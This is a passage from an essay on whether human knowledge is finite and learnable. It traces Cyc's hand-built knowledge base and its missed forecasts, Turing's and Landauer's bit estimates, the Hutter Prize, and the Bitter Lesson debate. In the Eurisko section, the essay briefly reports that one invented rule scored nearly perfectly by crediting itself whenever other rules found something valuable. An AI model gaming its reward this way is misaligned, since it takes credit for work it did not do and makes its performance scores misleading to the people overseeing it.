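Lenat's answer to the regress is that knowledge about when a fact applies can go into the same store as the fact. One of his devices is to treat assertions as true by default, such as "dogs have four legs" or "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts", which is wrong during heart surgery. Cyc's staff at first gave each assertion a numerical degree of certainty, but people were inventing figures like 0.99982, and builders of such systems tend to adjust the last decimals to make one rule beat another.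 The staff switched to statements such as "A is less likely than B", and Cyc now weighs arguments for and against a conclusion.

The other device is the context. Cyc's staff place each assertion in one or more explicit contexts, which differ in what they assume. The ordinary context for assertions about noses and hearts assumes healthy, sighted people and enough light. "You cannot see anything" is true in the context of total darkness, and doesn't conflict with assertions in the ordinary context. When Cyc carries an assertion from one context to another, it must also carry any assumptions the two don't share. By 1995 Cyc had hundreds of long-lived contexts, including ones for weddings, camping trips and supermarkets. A context can also be as brief as one point in a conversation, where "now" and "he" have definite meanings, which partly answers Cantwell Smith's point.

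These devices weaken the regress argument more than Dreyfus allowed. A program can stop at facts that usually hold and reason from them until it meets an exception, which is roughly what people seem to do. It doesn't need facts that mean the same in every situation. But Lenat doesn't explain how a program would find out which context it is in. One of his prototypes checked personnel records for absurdities, such as employees hired before they were born, but its builders had already settled the context. On a street or at a party, the machine would have to work out the context itself, which is the ability Dreyfus said was missing.

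Dreyfus also expected a program to slow down as its store of knowledge grew, because it would have more to search, whereas people who know more about a situation find the relevant fact more easily. Lenat proposed to watch where the search was slow, work out what knowledge people use to skip the irrelevant parts, and enter that as well. Dreyfus replied that this would only add more to search. Cyc's general-purpose reasoner did slow down badly, as Dreyfus would have expected, but the specialised reasoners that replaced it were a remedy he hadn't considered.

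They also disagreed about whether common sense requires a body. Lenat and Feigenbaum had traced everyday metaphors back to notions such as pain, cold and inside, and Dreyfus observed that these all belong to creatures with bodies. His opponents cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was born blind and unable to read braille but had picked up common sense from books read aloud to her. Dreyfus answered that she still had feelings, a body that moved through the world, and long practice in dealing with people. No human example could settle this, since every human has a body. Language models have no body and learn mostly from text, yet they easily work out that in "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it", Mary wants the dog, which counts against Dreyfus on this point.

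In a television series around 1990, Lenat gave Cyc a 60 per cent chance of success. Dreyfus predicted in 1992 that the attempt to build intelligence out of facts and rules would probably be over by the end of the century, though he did not claim to have proved it impossible. He was almost as doubtful about machines that learn. He argued that they don't need everything written down, but will generalise as people do only if they share enough of people's concerns and make-up. He illustrated this with a story, which may be a legend, about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks in a forest. It learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day. Dreyfus thought that building a machine similar enough to us was at least as unlikely as completing the list of facts and rules, and he expected no substantial progress in the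 foreseeable future. The half of his forecast about learning machines has failed. Trained models now generalise well enough to hold a conversation on almost any subject, though they still sometimes learn irrelevant patterns, like the network in the story.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, went further than Dreyfus and argued that general AI of any kind is impossible, even with neural networks. They agree with Dreyfus about hand-written rules, but they rely on mathematics where he relied on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger. Their premises are that a machine with human-level intelligence would have to emulate the human nervous system, that emulating a system takes a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and that nobody can build such a model of a system as complex as the brain. The first premise is the weak one, because language models can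 converse without predicting what any particular brain will do. The book, which has a section on why conversation machines "are doomed to fail", was published three months before ChatGPT was released.

### Explanations that nobody has thought of

A store of knowledge contains only what people knew when they filled it. In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper used the growth of knowledge to argue against theories of historical destiny. He reasoned that the course of history depends heavily on what people come to know, that nobody can predict this by scientific methods, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. The second premise is nearly a logical truth, since anyone who could state next year's discovery today would already have made it.

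The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, has applied this view of knowledge to AI. He holds that people create explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, rather than by deriving them from observations or existing beliefs. In his view, a machine has general intelligence only if it can create new explanations, and no quantity of stored ones will give it that ability. He thinks a program with this ability must be possible, because a universal computer can simulate any physical process, including a brain, but that people don't yet understand how they create explanations well enough to write one.

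Believers in the finite list have a good reply for mathematics. A theorem that nobody has proved yet already follows from the axioms, so any store that contains the axioms implies it, and a program that went through all the proofs in order of length would eventually reach it. (AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, using methods far quicker than this search.) The reply doesn't work for physics. Relativity did not follow from what physicists believed in 1900, because it contradicted some of it.

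But even a new physical theory is a text, and every text a person could read is among Leibniz's strings, so the list of possible explanations is finite. Its good entries are unmarked, which is the same problem Forman found in the list of truths. Nobody could test all 30<sup>100</sup> strings of just a hundred symbols, so a machine has to guess well. Lenat and Feigenbaum held that good guessing comes from rules of thumb, which people can write down like any other knowledge. Lenat had some evidence for this. In the 1970s he had written AM, a program that used such rules to explore elementary mathematics and arrived at prime numbers, which he had not entered. In 1995 he added that learning "occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", so a machine needs a large stock of knowledge before it can extend it. A follower of Popper can answer that AM rediscovered what its author knew, and that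 today's rules of thumb may not help find an idea that breaks with them.

If Deutsch is right, a machine with a complete store of knowledge would answer questions well but contribute nothing new to science. The same would be true of a trained model, unless its training had given it the ability to create explanations.

Popper's argument also bears on the forecasts. If general AI depends on an idea that nobody has had, nobody can say when it will arrive. Lenat and Feigenbaum's dates depend on their "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis," which in effect means that no such idea is missing. Popper's second premise does allow some predictions. Biologists can estimate how many new species they will describe next year without knowing which ones. Predicting when a team will enter its millionth frame is similar, but predicting when somebody will work out how people create explanations is not.

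## The case that knowledge is bounded but has to be learned

Most arguments against the list are about writing knowledge down and don't show that people know a great deal. Someone could agree with Lenat that human knowledge has a limit, perhaps a low one, and with Polanyi that nobody can write it all out. The mathematician Alan Turing took roughly this position more than thirty years before Cyc, because he had worked out how long the writing would take.

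### Turing's sum

Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a computer would need to play the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and Turing leaned towards the low end. He thought that people use only a small fraction of it for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it for keeping visual impressions. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits to play well, "at any rate against a blind man". He put the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at twice that.

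Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that speed, 10<sup>9</sup> digits take a million days. He thought about sixty people could do it in fifty years, which would require each of them to work 333 days a year and throw nothing away. With 250 working days a year, the job would take sixty people 67 years. His total of three thousand person-years is fifteen times what Lenat and Feigenbaum later estimated for Cyc.

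Turing said a faster method seemed desirable, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He compared a newborn's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program. Experimenters would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change it, and keep the better version. He expected this to be faster than evolution, which works in a similar way, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can pick a change that might fix it.

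Rewards and punishments could be only part of the teaching. Turing pointed out that the amount of information they convey can't exceed the number of times the teacher uses them. Giving a billion of them, at one a second, day and night, would take about 32 years. The teacher therefore also had to be able to tell the machine things in a language.

Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. In one version, it would start with a complete system of logical inference, and its store would hold mostly definitions and propositions. That version is close to Cyc, with a teacher instead of a staff. But Turing expected the teacher of any learning machine to be largely ignorant of what happened inside it, whereas Cyc's staff can read every entry. He had built one small child machine and taught it a few things, but he didn't consider the experiment really successful.

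### Two bits a second

Turing's 10<sup>9</sup> was a guess. In 1986 Landauer, the psychologist whose measurements Minsky cites, reached nearly the same number from experiments. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988) that earlier estimates had started from the brain's parts. John von Neumann had added up all the nerve impulses of a lifetime and got 10<sup>20</sup> bits, and others had counted the connections between brain cells. Landauer instead treated memory as a channel from the past to the future, and measured how much of what went in came out again.

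Landauer analysed experiments, his own and other people's, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes to days later, they took true-or-false or multiple-choice tests, which pick up even faint memories. Often a second group took the same test without having studied the material, and the difference in scores showed how much the first group had remembered rather than guessed. He then divided the amount remembered by the time spent studying and got close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

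For pictures, he converted test scores into bits by assuming that memory gives each picture a random code. Suppose the codes are 14 bits long, so there are 16,384 possible codes, and somebody has seen 2,500 pictures. About one new picture in seven will share a code with an old one. When asked which of those two pictures is familiar, the person has to guess and is wrong half the time, which gives about 7 per cent wrong answers. A score of 93 per cent therefore implies roughly 14 bits a picture. *Detailed Visual Memory Capacity Is Present Early in Childhood* reports that Brady and colleagues applied this model to adults who had scored 93 per cent and got 13.8 bits.

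Somebody who is awake for sixteen hours a day is awake for about 1.5 billion seconds in seventy years. At two bits a second, they would store about 3 billion bits, or 370 megabytes, in that time, and about 0.9 billion bits by the age of 21, which is close to Turing's guess. The rate allows for what people forget between study and test, but not for what they forget over the following decades, so the lifetime total is probably too high. It also leaves out bodily skills such as riding a bicycle, which Landauer didn't measure. Merkle thought the estimate was accurate only to within a factor of ten.

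A separate line of work gives an estimate of similar size. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* summarises results from the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who found that people process only about 10 bits a second in activities such as typing, speaking and solving a Rubik's cube, while their senses take in about a billion bits a second. Someone who remembered everything they processed at 10 bits a second would have only 15 billion bits after seventy years.

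If Landauer is right, a person retains as many bits in just over eight minutes as Turing could write in a day. For people, at least, learning knowledge is far quicker than writing it out.

### Bits and concepts

Turing and Landauer arrived at a billion bits, and Lenat and Feigenbaum at a million concepts. A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. A count of concepts gives the number of records in a store but not how much information each record holds, whereas a number of bits measures the length of the whole store when written as compactly as possible.

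Statements can be converted into bits. A fact such as (Fido, is a, dog) has three parts. If each part names one of a million concepts, it takes about 20 bits, so the whole fact takes about 60. At Cyc's average, a million concepts would need 17 million statements, or about 1.02 billion bits.

The closeness to Turing's figure is a coincidence. Many of Cyc's rules are longer than three terms, a better code would give common concepts shorter names, and much of what Landauer measured would be faces, tunes and other things that Cyc leaves out. But a million concepts and a billion bits could easily describe the same store of knowledge, so the two figures are compatible.

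Bits also let us compare parts of what a person knows. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated that an average English-speaking adult has learned 12.5 million bits about the language, including its sounds, words, meanings and grammar, which is only about one per cent of a billion bits.

### Learning from text

None of this showed engineers how to build a child machine. By the 2000s they had a great deal of text, and some found that fairly simple programs could learn a surprising amount from it. Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, compared the Brown Corpus, which contains a million English words, with a trillion-word collection that Google released in 2006. Google's collection came from unfiltered web pages and was full of broken sentences and spelling mistakes. It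 listed how often each sequence of up to five words occurred.

A program can predict text from a list of phrases and their counts by dividing one count by another. If "the horse was led" occurs 200 times and "the horse was led into" occurs 90 times, the program gives "into" a 45 per cent chance of coming next, without anyone having entered facts about horses.

Leibniz's list gave no indication of which strings were worth having, and the counts give some. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>20</sup> five-word sequences, and a trillion words of text can contain at most one in a hundred million of them. The program learns which sequences people use, but not which are true.

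The three Google researchers preferred this to writing rules for two reasons. First, they thought labelling the web with its meanings by hand was too expensive, so programs had to learn them, according to a post by the blogger jvangael (2009) that shares the article's title. Second, language had resisted neat description. Halevy and colleagues noted that an informal grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages and is still incomplete. According to Marques's notes on the article, they also argued that people could in principle draw endless distinctions but tend to care about only a finite number, so a large enough sample contains what a program needs.

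Five-word sequences were too short to capture common sense. In Lenat's sentence about the horse with the wet head, seven words separate "horse" from "head", so a table of five-word counts can't connect them. Today's language models can, because they process far longer stretches of text. They are much more complicated than a table of counts and train on even more data, but they still learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text.

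### Compression as a test

The better a program predicts a text, the fewer bits it needs to store it. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter has paid people to exploit this since 2006. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, entrants have to shrink enwik9, the first gigabyte of an English Wikipedia file, so that a program can restore it exactly. Hutter reasons that Wikipedia is a broad snapshot of human knowledge, and that a program has to find its regularities to compress it well.

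A compressor of this kind gives every possible next character a probability. Storing the character that comes next takes one bit if its probability was one half, and ten bits if it was 1 in 1,024. The program that restores the text makes the same predictions, so it can recover each character from the stored bits. If the program gives "France" a high probability after "Paris is the capital of", storing the word takes almost no space. The size of the restoring program counts towards the score, because entrants could otherwise hide the encyclopedia inside it.

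In September 2024, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll set the record listed on the prize's page, 110,793,128 bytes, which is about a ninth of the original size, or 0.89 billion bits. That is close to Turing's number but isn't independent evidence for it, because the result depends on the size of the sample. Slashdot's *Sixth 'Hutter Prize' Awarded for Achieving New Data Compression Milestone* notes that the sample's billion characters are about what a person can read in a lifetime. A sample ten times as large would have given a much larger result. Many of the bits also encode the exact wording, which no reader remembers.

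The Hutter Prize probably no longer measures progress in AI. The record has fallen by only 5 per cent since 2019, while language models have improved enormously. Gwern, in *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, blames the rule that counts the program's size towards the total. A model that is a terabyte larger and saves a hundredth of a bit per character reduces the total only after about 800 terabytes of text, and the prize uses one gigabyte. Entrants are also limited to roughly one processor core and 10 gigabytes of memory. Fraser (2026), in the January talk *The Hutter Prize*, asked whether the entries were learning grammar, meaning or just Wikipedia's formatting, and whether a better score meant more intelligence.

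Gwern accepts the link between prediction and intelligence but wants to change the test. Programs would predict future edits to Wikipedia, so nobody could store the answers in advance, and larger programs would not be penalized. The goal would no longer be to find the smallest possible store of knowledge.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he described a pattern he saw repeated over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know into a program, which satisfies them and helps at first, but progress later levels off. Then someone does far better with a general method, search or learning, that can use much more computing power. Sutton thought researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if their computing power were fixed,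 when its cost has been falling exponentially.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Chess supports only half of his point, since Deep Blue combined search with handwritten rules, and Sutton says learning played no big role in it. The other three fit better. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained specialists' knowledge of words and sounds. Neural networks later did even better with even less human knowledge.

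Sutton accepts only part of the third view. He agrees that machines have to learn, but he calls the complexity of the world "endless", so in his view there is no finite total of knowledge for a machine to reach. He wants programs that can make discoveries, and thinks building in what people have already discovered gets in the way.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so it is hard to say whether they confirm the lesson. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutton in *Richard Sutton*, an interview of September 2025. Sutton answered that such models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, and that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. He also said that the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything in advance. A new employee, for example, has to learn what their particular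 clients like, and no training text contains that.

Patel thought that imitating people gives a model a good starting point for learning by trial and error. In a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he compared human text to fossil fuels, a necessary step towards something else. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, added that a machine that discarded what evolution and culture had learned would need an enormous amount of computation to relearn it. The record in mathematics so far favours Patel, because language models with further training on problems have gone from school exercises to proving open conjectures. Sutton had already made an exception for mathematics, where a program can have the goal of finding a proof. His doubts carry more weight for work whose answers are harder to check.

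Anna Rogers objects to the bitter lesson in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR. A chess program can generate unlimited games by itself, but somebody has to write every useful page of text. Rogers concludes that larger language models depend more on handmade knowledge than earlier programs did. The knowledge has moved from the program into the training data. Text also covers common subjects thoroughly and rare ones thinly, and it goes out of date, so people have to keep writing more.

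### Learning at the edge

Lenat's principle that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows is an objection to all of this. A child who knows nothing about numbers learns nothing from a lesson on fractions. On this view, a machine that starts out like Turing's blank notebook has nothing to build on, so people must first enter a large part of its knowledge by hand, until it can learn faster by reading.

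Landauer's results are some evidence against the idea that people learn only what connects with their existing knowledge. If that were true, people should retain nonsense syllables far more slowly than sentences, but his volunteers retained both at about two bits a second. This evidence isn't decisive, because the volunteers already knew the letters and sounds that make up the syllables. A sentence also contains fewer bits per word than nonsense because readers can predict part of it, so the volunteers could remember many more words from sentences at the same bit rate.

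Language models are better evidence. They start training as random numbers, with no hand-entered knowledge, and learn to hold a conversation. They may well learn simple patterns before hard ones, as Lenat's principle would suggest, but they learn both from the same text. So Lenat could be right that learning builds on earlier learning and wrong that people have to enter the first layer by hand. Rogers's point partly supports Lenat, though, because people did write the text, and they wrote far more than Cyc's staff could ever have entered.

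### What this view predicted

Memory alone wasn't enough for machines to match people, although the obvious forecast, if knowledge is a store of fixed size, is that they would do so soon after they had room for it. Turing expected his ideas to be tested by the end of the century. Merkle thought in 1988 that a machine with human abilities would need little more hardware than people already had, "if only we knew the correct way to organize that hardware". By about 2000, home computers had Turing's 10<sup>9</sup> bits of memory (125 megabytes), but none of them could play the imitation game well. Today's large models take up hundreds of gigabytes, more than a thousand times Turing's figure.

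The arguments of Halevy and colleagues and of Sutton lead to a different forecast, which doesn't depend on a total number of statements. Programs should improve as they get more data and computing power, and the number of statements entered by hand should make little difference. A forecaster would then track the price of computing and the supply of text instead of counting entries. Computing and text can both run into limits, and Sutton spoke of language models improving with computation only "up to the limits of the Internet".

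Some people who bet on scale have since qualified the forecast. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026 onward, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If he is right that progress again depends on new ideas, Popper's argument that nobody can predict new ideas applies to this forecast as well as to Lenat's.

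## Cyc: whether a hand-built store begins to learn by itself

Lenat, like Turing and Sutton, expected machines to learn most of what they know, but he thought people first had to enter a layer of common sense by hand. Over four decades of work on Cyc, he predicted in print when learning would take over and how large the knowledge base would be by then. These predictions can now be compared with what happened.

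### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Lenat's reasons went back to AM, the 1970s program that arrived at prime numbers on its own. AM started with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb. For instance, if a concept had very few examples, one rule made AM try a slightly looser version of it. AM kept the results that its rules rated as interesting and built on them. At first it surprised Lenat hundreds of times. Then the discoveries stopped, and AM went back to elementary arithmetic.

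Lenat thought AM had used up its rules, so he wrote a successor, Eurisko, that could change its own rules and invent new ones. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields. In 1981 he used it to design a fleet for a tournament of a space-war game and won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and lightly armed, against opponents who typically had about twenty big ones. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit, since he went through Eurisko's results every morning and threw out the bad rules. One rule it invented earned a nearly perfect score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

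Eurisko stalled as well. In their 1987 paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the two programs to a campfire that dies because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. They thought the programs had enough methods but too little knowledge to apply them to. People who are stuck can borrow an idea from a distant subject, as doctors do when they talk of containing an infection, but Eurisko had too little knowledge to do this.

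The programs may instead have stalled because of how they represented ideas. By 1984 Lenat himself had concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language he wrote it in. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another sensible mathematical function, whereas a small change to a rule of thumb usually produces nonsense. Lenat designed a new language for Eurisko to deal with this problem, and when Eurisko stalled anyway, he blamed the lack of common sense. Other researchers couldn't check that guess, because Lenat published the code of neither program and nobody had a large store of common-sense knowledge to test it with.

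### How the store was supposed to take over

In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) saw two ways to give a machine as much knowledge as a person has. One was to build in a newborn's instincts, give the machine a body, and let it bump into walls and go to kindergarten, which is close to Turing's child machine. The other, which he called priming the pump, was to write down everything a newspaper writer assumes readers already know. Teachers could then educate the machine in the ordinary way, with graded reading and good questions.

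The 1987 paper explains the takeover with three curves, which show how fast a machine gains knowledge depending on how much it already has.

- Hand entry is nearly flat, because a team adds about as much to a large store as to a small one. Lenat and Feigenbaum didn't know which way it would tilt. Finding the related concepts takes longer in a bigger store, but a bigger store also has more entries to copy from.
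- Learning by reading starts near zero and climbs, because a program that knows more can make sense of more sentences.
- Learning by discovery also climbs, but it matters most at the frontier of human knowledge, where there is nothing left to read.

The crossover point is the size at which the program starts adding more items by reading than people add by hand. Suppose a team enters 100,000 items a year, and the program learns one new item a year for every ten it holds. Reading would add 10,000 items a year when the store holds 100,000, and 100,000 a year, as many as the team, when it holds a million. After that, the team's share of new items would keep shrinking. Starting empty and growing from both sources, the store would reach the crossover in about seven years. If the program instead learned only one item a year for every thousand it holds, the crossover would be at 100 million items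 and take nearly seven hundred years to reach.

The forecast therefore depends on a ratio that nobody had measured, because no program was yet learning from text in this way. It also assumes that the program can add what it reads without help. If a person has to check each new item, the program can add items no faster than the person checks them, and the store never reaches a crossover, however large it gets.

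### What the staff entered

In 1985 Lenat and his colleagues Mayank Prakash and Mary Shepherd published the first plan for Cyc and worked through one encyclopedia article as an example. It was a short entry on coke, the fuel. Part of their first version looked like this:

```
Coke
  basicKindOf: SolidFuelSubstances
  color: Gray
  hardness: High
  porosity: High
  usedAsInputTo: Smelting
```

Each line is a fact, but the staff soon found that some lines were not specific enough. Coke is hard compared with other solid fuels but not compared with diamond, so they replaced the line on hardness with one that specifies the comparison. The statement that grebes have small wings was also ambiguous. The staff counted six possible meanings, including that the wings are short in inches, short for a grebe's body, or short compared with those of other water birds. They meant that a grebe's wings are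 smaller in proportion to its body than those of a typical water bird.

The team then wrote down what the article had left out, such as that fuels store energy for later use and that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials. A reader needs to know both to see why anybody would turn coal into coke. The team was surprised by how much of this unstated knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

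General knowledge of this kind takes the form of rules. Lenat and Marcus give the rule that people love their children, as Cyc's logic would have it:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

One rule is that every person loves their children. It helps answer whether someone who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The person loves her because she is their child. A first step is a significant achievement, and someone who sees an event knows who did what. People are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something, and happy people smile. To find this chain, the program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines that assumption with the rules until it reaches a contradiction.

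Each of these rules has exceptions. If six rules each held 95 per cent of the time and their exceptions were independent, all six would hold at once about 74 per cent of the time. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and they acknowledge that long chains can go wrong. If a hundred rules each held 99 per cent of the time, again with independent exceptions, all of them would hold at once only about 37 per cent of the time, though the conclusion might still be true for some other reason. The risk is greater for a store that adds its own conclusions and then reasons from them, so it makes sense that the staff kept checking entries.

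The 1985 paper also gives an example of what Lenat hoped to gain. A medical program of the time might contain the rule that if a doctor asks whether a patient has a symptom and the patient says yes, the patient has it, but the program would not understand what those words mean. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) repeats Lenat's favourite story, in which a program diagnosed his Chevrolet with measles. Cyc would connect the interview with its general entries on communicating and remembering, which include conditions such as the listener understanding and the speaker wanting to tell the truth. By reversing each condition, Cyc could work out that the medical rule fails if the patient misunderstood the question, lied, or remembered wrongly. Nobody would have to enter those exceptions for this rule, or for any other rule about asking questions.

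### The plan of 1985

The team planned to enter a one-volume desk encyclopedia in two stages. In the first, they would work carefully through about 400 articles, chosen to be as different as possible. Articles on lions and tigers counted as one type, and articles on cheese and cheesemaking as two. By the end of this stage, they expected to have about 10,000 concepts, half of them general common sense.

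Then 10 to 50 people with little training would add the other 99 per cent by copying and editing entries. To enter Britannia metal, an alloy, they would copy the entry for pewter and change what differed. Most of the 30,000 articles were a single paragraph, and the team allowed one paragraph per person per day, or about 150 person-years in total. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had nine times as many articles, averaging five times the length, so it would have needed nearly 7,000 person-years.

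In the autumn of 1985, each new article needed dozens of new common-sense concepts. In the plan, the team guessed that this would settle at about 0.1 per article after a few thousand articles, so the remaining 27,000 or so would need only 2,700 more concepts. If it did, common sense would be finite in practice, because a team could nearly finish recording it. If it didn't, they wrote, that would be an interesting finding about common sense, and they might have to find new ways to organise the store.

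By 1989 Lenat reported that the basic concepts had begun to converge and that each new fact took less work to add than the last. He gave no figure for new concepts per article, so his report supports the direction of the prediction but not its size. By then the team was using the encyclopedia mainly to find out what its writers took for granted, and no longer aimed to cover all of its contents.

### Forecasts and outcomes

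The later forecasts were about size, money and dates.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 articles in about 150 person-years, by 1993 | The team turned to the common sense behind the articles |
| 1987 | Under a million concepts in 200 person-years, for $50 million, in about a decade | About 100,000 concepts after 100 person-years, in 1995 |
| 1989 | From half a million entries to about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994, when Cyc would start learning mostly on its own | About a million hand-written entries in 1995 |
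| 1995 | High hopes for learning from text within ten years | Staff still checked every entry by hand in 2023 |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, as many as a typical person knows | About 25 million in 2021 |

The boldest forecast, made in 1989, was that Cyc would hold 50 million items by the end of 1994. The team had entered half a million in about five years, or 100,000 a year. To meet the forecast, they would have had to enter about ten million a year, a hundred times as many, before the crossover that was supposed to speed up the work. Lenat gave a date for the crossover, September 1, 1994, exactly ten years after the project began, though he called this answer tongue-in-cheek.

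In 1995 Lenat reported that the team had spent a person-century and written about a million general assertions using 100,000 concepts. The 1987 plan had called for twice the labour and ten times as many concepts. He said the intention from the start had been to write a million axioms by hand as a critical mass, with learning to begin in the mid-1990s. By his account, Cyc had reached the critical mass on time but was still "moving toward the transition point" at which it would support learning.

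In 2001 Lenat hoped that volunteers on the web would add ten million assertions to Cyc in 2002 and many more in the years after. He thought Cyc might have learned everything that people know by about 2011 and would then need to run experiments to learn more. Far fewer people volunteered than he needed.

MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use after 31 years. Lenat attributed this partly to "the doneness of Cyc" and said that most of what was left belonged to particular fields such as finance or oncology. This broad coverage was meant to let Cyc learn by itself, but it had not gone on to do so.

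Yuxi Liu's essay on Cyc's history, which Tsai (2025) excerpts in *Obituary for Cyc*, gives totals of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Other accounts roughly match the first two figures. Lenat and Marcus give 2,000 person-years and "tens of millions" of assertions, and PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, an obituary reposted on a mailing list, gives more than 2,000 years and more than 25 million rules. The cost is harder to confirm, but it works out to $100,000 per person-year, which is plausible and well below the $250,000 implied by the 1987 budget. By Liu's totals, Cyc cost four times what Lenat and Feigenbaum expected because it took ten times the labour.

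The same figures give a rough test of whether the work sped up. By 1995, the average was 10,000 assertions per person-year (a million in 100 person-years). After nearly forty years of work, it was 12,500 to 15,000 (25 to 30 million in 2,000 person-years), at most 50% higher. If the store had been doing a growing share of its own learning, the average should have risen many times over. An average can hide a late speed-up, and some of the labour went into software and customers' projects, but neither could plausibly hide the store taking over the learning.

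### The moving crossover

Lenat gave several estimates of the crossover size. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum thought 20 to 50 per cent of a million concepts would be enough. At ten assertions per concept, Cyc's ratio in 1995, that is two to five million assertions. Lenat's figure was about 50 million entries in 1989, about ten million facts in 1991 and a million axioms in 1995. The 2001 figure of 100 million was the size of a typical person's knowledge, which Cyc was to reach with help from volunteers.

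Some of this variation comes from the units, since an "entry" in 1989 need not be the same thing as an axiom in 1995, but the units can't explain all of it. Cyc has passed the sizes given in 1987, 1991 and 1995 with no sign of a takeover, which is evidence against those forecasts. It never reached 50 or 100 million, so a takeover at one of those sizes is still possible. At Cyc's average speed, growing from 25 or 30 million to 100 million would take roughly another 5,000 person-years. Nothing learned from Cyc so far gives a reason to expect the takeover at 100 million rather than at a billion.

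### Why it didn't start learning

Cyc never became good enough at translating ordinary English into its logic. Lenat and Marcus say that templates make it fairly easy to turn the logic into stilted but readable English, but that understanding English is as hard as AI itself. They also say that although software had sped up data entry, a person still checked whether each axiom was true by default, whether it was general enough, and which contexts it belonged to before it went in. As long as that check is required, Cyc can't add knowledge by reading faster than its staff can review it.

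Translating "grebes have small wings" is hard because a program has to pick one of six meanings, and to do so it needs to know about birds, bodies and what writers usually compare. Lenat argued that a big enough store would supply that knowledge. In the 1995 article he gave other cases, such as "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", where a reader has to work out who "they" are. He wrote that statistics could not settle such questions, but that they became trivial for a program that knew a few things about police and demonstrators.

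He was wrong about the statistics, since language models now handle sentences like this easily. Their success doesn't rule out that a hand-built store could have reached the same point, though Cyc didn't with 25 million entries.

More money could not have sped up the work much either. The 1985 plan depended on a large team, and Lenat and his colleagues wrote that continued failure to use one well could be fatal to the project. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, tried larger teams, total output generally fell. The larger teams were less coherent and had longer chains of reporting. A forecast based on entries per person would have assumed that doubling the team doubled its output.

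Cyc also failed to grow through other researchers' work. Lenat and his colleagues had expected others to build their programs inside Cyc because it would already hold so much, and each new program would then add to the store. But Cycorp kept the full system private and withdrew the smaller public version, OpenCyc, in 2017. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), a paper that shares Lenat's wish for AI that reasons explicitly, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as "lukewarm" and suggests that this may be partly because Cyc was closed. The physicist and software designer Stephen Wolfram admired Cyc but never managed to use it. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), he still calls it a "magnificent experiment".

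### What nobody measured

It is clearer that Cyc didn't learn by itself than how good it is. Tests made of sentences like the one about the police have existed for years, but Cycorp has published no score on them. In 2015 Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, both sympathetic to Lenat's aims, complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of Cyc. Some organisations had tested it but kept the results private.

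The available evidence comes mostly from customers' projects. The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital, used Cyc to turn doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches. Lenat later said that the job took 120,000 new assertions, about half a per cent of the store, and that 95 per cent of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already in the store. If so, Cyc's general knowledge was useful, and a program written only for that hospital would have had to duplicate much of it. But the 95 per cent figure is Lenat's own, and it doesn't show whether a simpler program could have answered the same questions with less knowledge.

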